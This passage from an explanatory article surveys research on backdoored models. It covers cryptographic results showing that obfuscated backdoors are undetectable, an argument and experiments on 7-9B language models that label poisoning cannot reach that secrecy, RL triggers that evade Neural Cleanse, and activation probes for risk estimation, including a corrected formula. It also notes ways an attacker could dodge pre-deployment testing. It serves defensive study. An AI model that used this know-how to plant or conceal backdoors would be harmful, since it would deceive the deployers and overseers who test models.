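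A real defender also needs the calculation to finish in reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. Suppose a robot uses a decision tree with 1,000 leaves to choose between two actions, and its inputs are uniformly random bits. A normal input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf more than 20 questions deep. If the backdoor changes fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf more than 20 questions deep in either the normal tree or the backdoored one. The defender can check the depth without any samples.

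Boolean circuits of polynomial size are at the other extreme, and can represent any efficient computation of this kind. An attacker can scramble a circuit with an indistinguishability obfuscator, a tool that makes two programs with the same behaviour look alike. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. These results are for classifiers, and the game covers a single input rather than a whole episode.

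### Whether training can produce such a backdoor

All these constructions let the attacker design the function or control the random numbers, but many published attacks only poison what the model learns from. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker limited to poisoned labels can't achieve cryptographic secrecy. For the attack to work, training must teach the model a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If training succeeds with m labelled examples, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and learn the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training fails and the attacker gets no working backdoor.

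Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The argument gives a reason to doubt that ordinary poisoning reaches the cryptographic limit, but it does not make detection easy. The defender needs labelled examples that include real triggers, and testers usually don't have these before deployment. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection.

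The proof extends to policies trained on human preferences, as some language models are, when an attacker poisons those preferences. It applies less directly when an attacker changes rewards while an agent explores, because the changed rewards affect which states the agent visits next. A seller who delivers a finished policy can write its weights directly, in which case the proof does not apply.

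The trained reinforcement-learning backdoors that PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse exposed are much easier to find than a cryptographic backdoor, whose trigger is a valid signature that no feasible search would find. The triggers in *TooBadRL*, which each change one input value, evaded Neural Cleanse, but a tester could find them by trying a range of values for each input.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

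With open weights, a tester can attach a probe, a test on the network's internal activity that signals whether the trigger is active. Srivastava defines the probe's quality γ (here not the discount factor) as

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs the probe flags and specificity is the share of other inputs it leaves alone. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one γ = 0. For Vyas and colleagues' activation detector, γ is 0.92 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.89, so at least one trained policy with a backdoor allows a good probe. Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated circuits allow none, since an efficient probe of quality γ would win their game with probability (1 + γ)/2.

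Srivastava claims that a tester can estimate the average loss in deployment to within e, with failure probability η, from

18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from evaluation. With γ = 0.8 and e = η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each. The proof contains an algebraic slip, however, and the estimate can be wrong however many samples the tester takes. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, the blue triangle is present on 10% of trips, and those trips alone cause a loss of 1. The true average loss is 0.1. Even if every sample comes from deployment, Srivastava's formulas settle at about 0.012.

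The part of the method that estimates how often the trigger occurs is sound. In this example the probe flags 18% of trips, nine points of which are false alarms. The tester subtracts the 10% that it would flag if there were no triangles and divides by γ:

(0.18 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.10.

About 1,150 deployment trips are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, if the tester knows the probe's error rates. Measuring the probe's sensitivity requires examples with the trigger, or at least with something that affects the network in the same way. If the tester can observe the loss on each deployment trip, they don't need a probe, because averaging the losses of about 740 trips gives the same accuracy.

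In both cases the samples must come from deployment, where the trigger occurs. If the seller's test warehouse has no triangles, 62,000 trips there will give an estimated trigger frequency near zero, even if the buyer's floor has triangles painted on it. Srivastava allows for samples from a similar but not identical setting. If the two settings differ by a total variation distance of τ, this can add up to τ to the error in the estimated risk. A trial run in the buyer's warehouse would keep τ small under normal conditions, but an attacker who can paint the floor could add the triangles after the trial.
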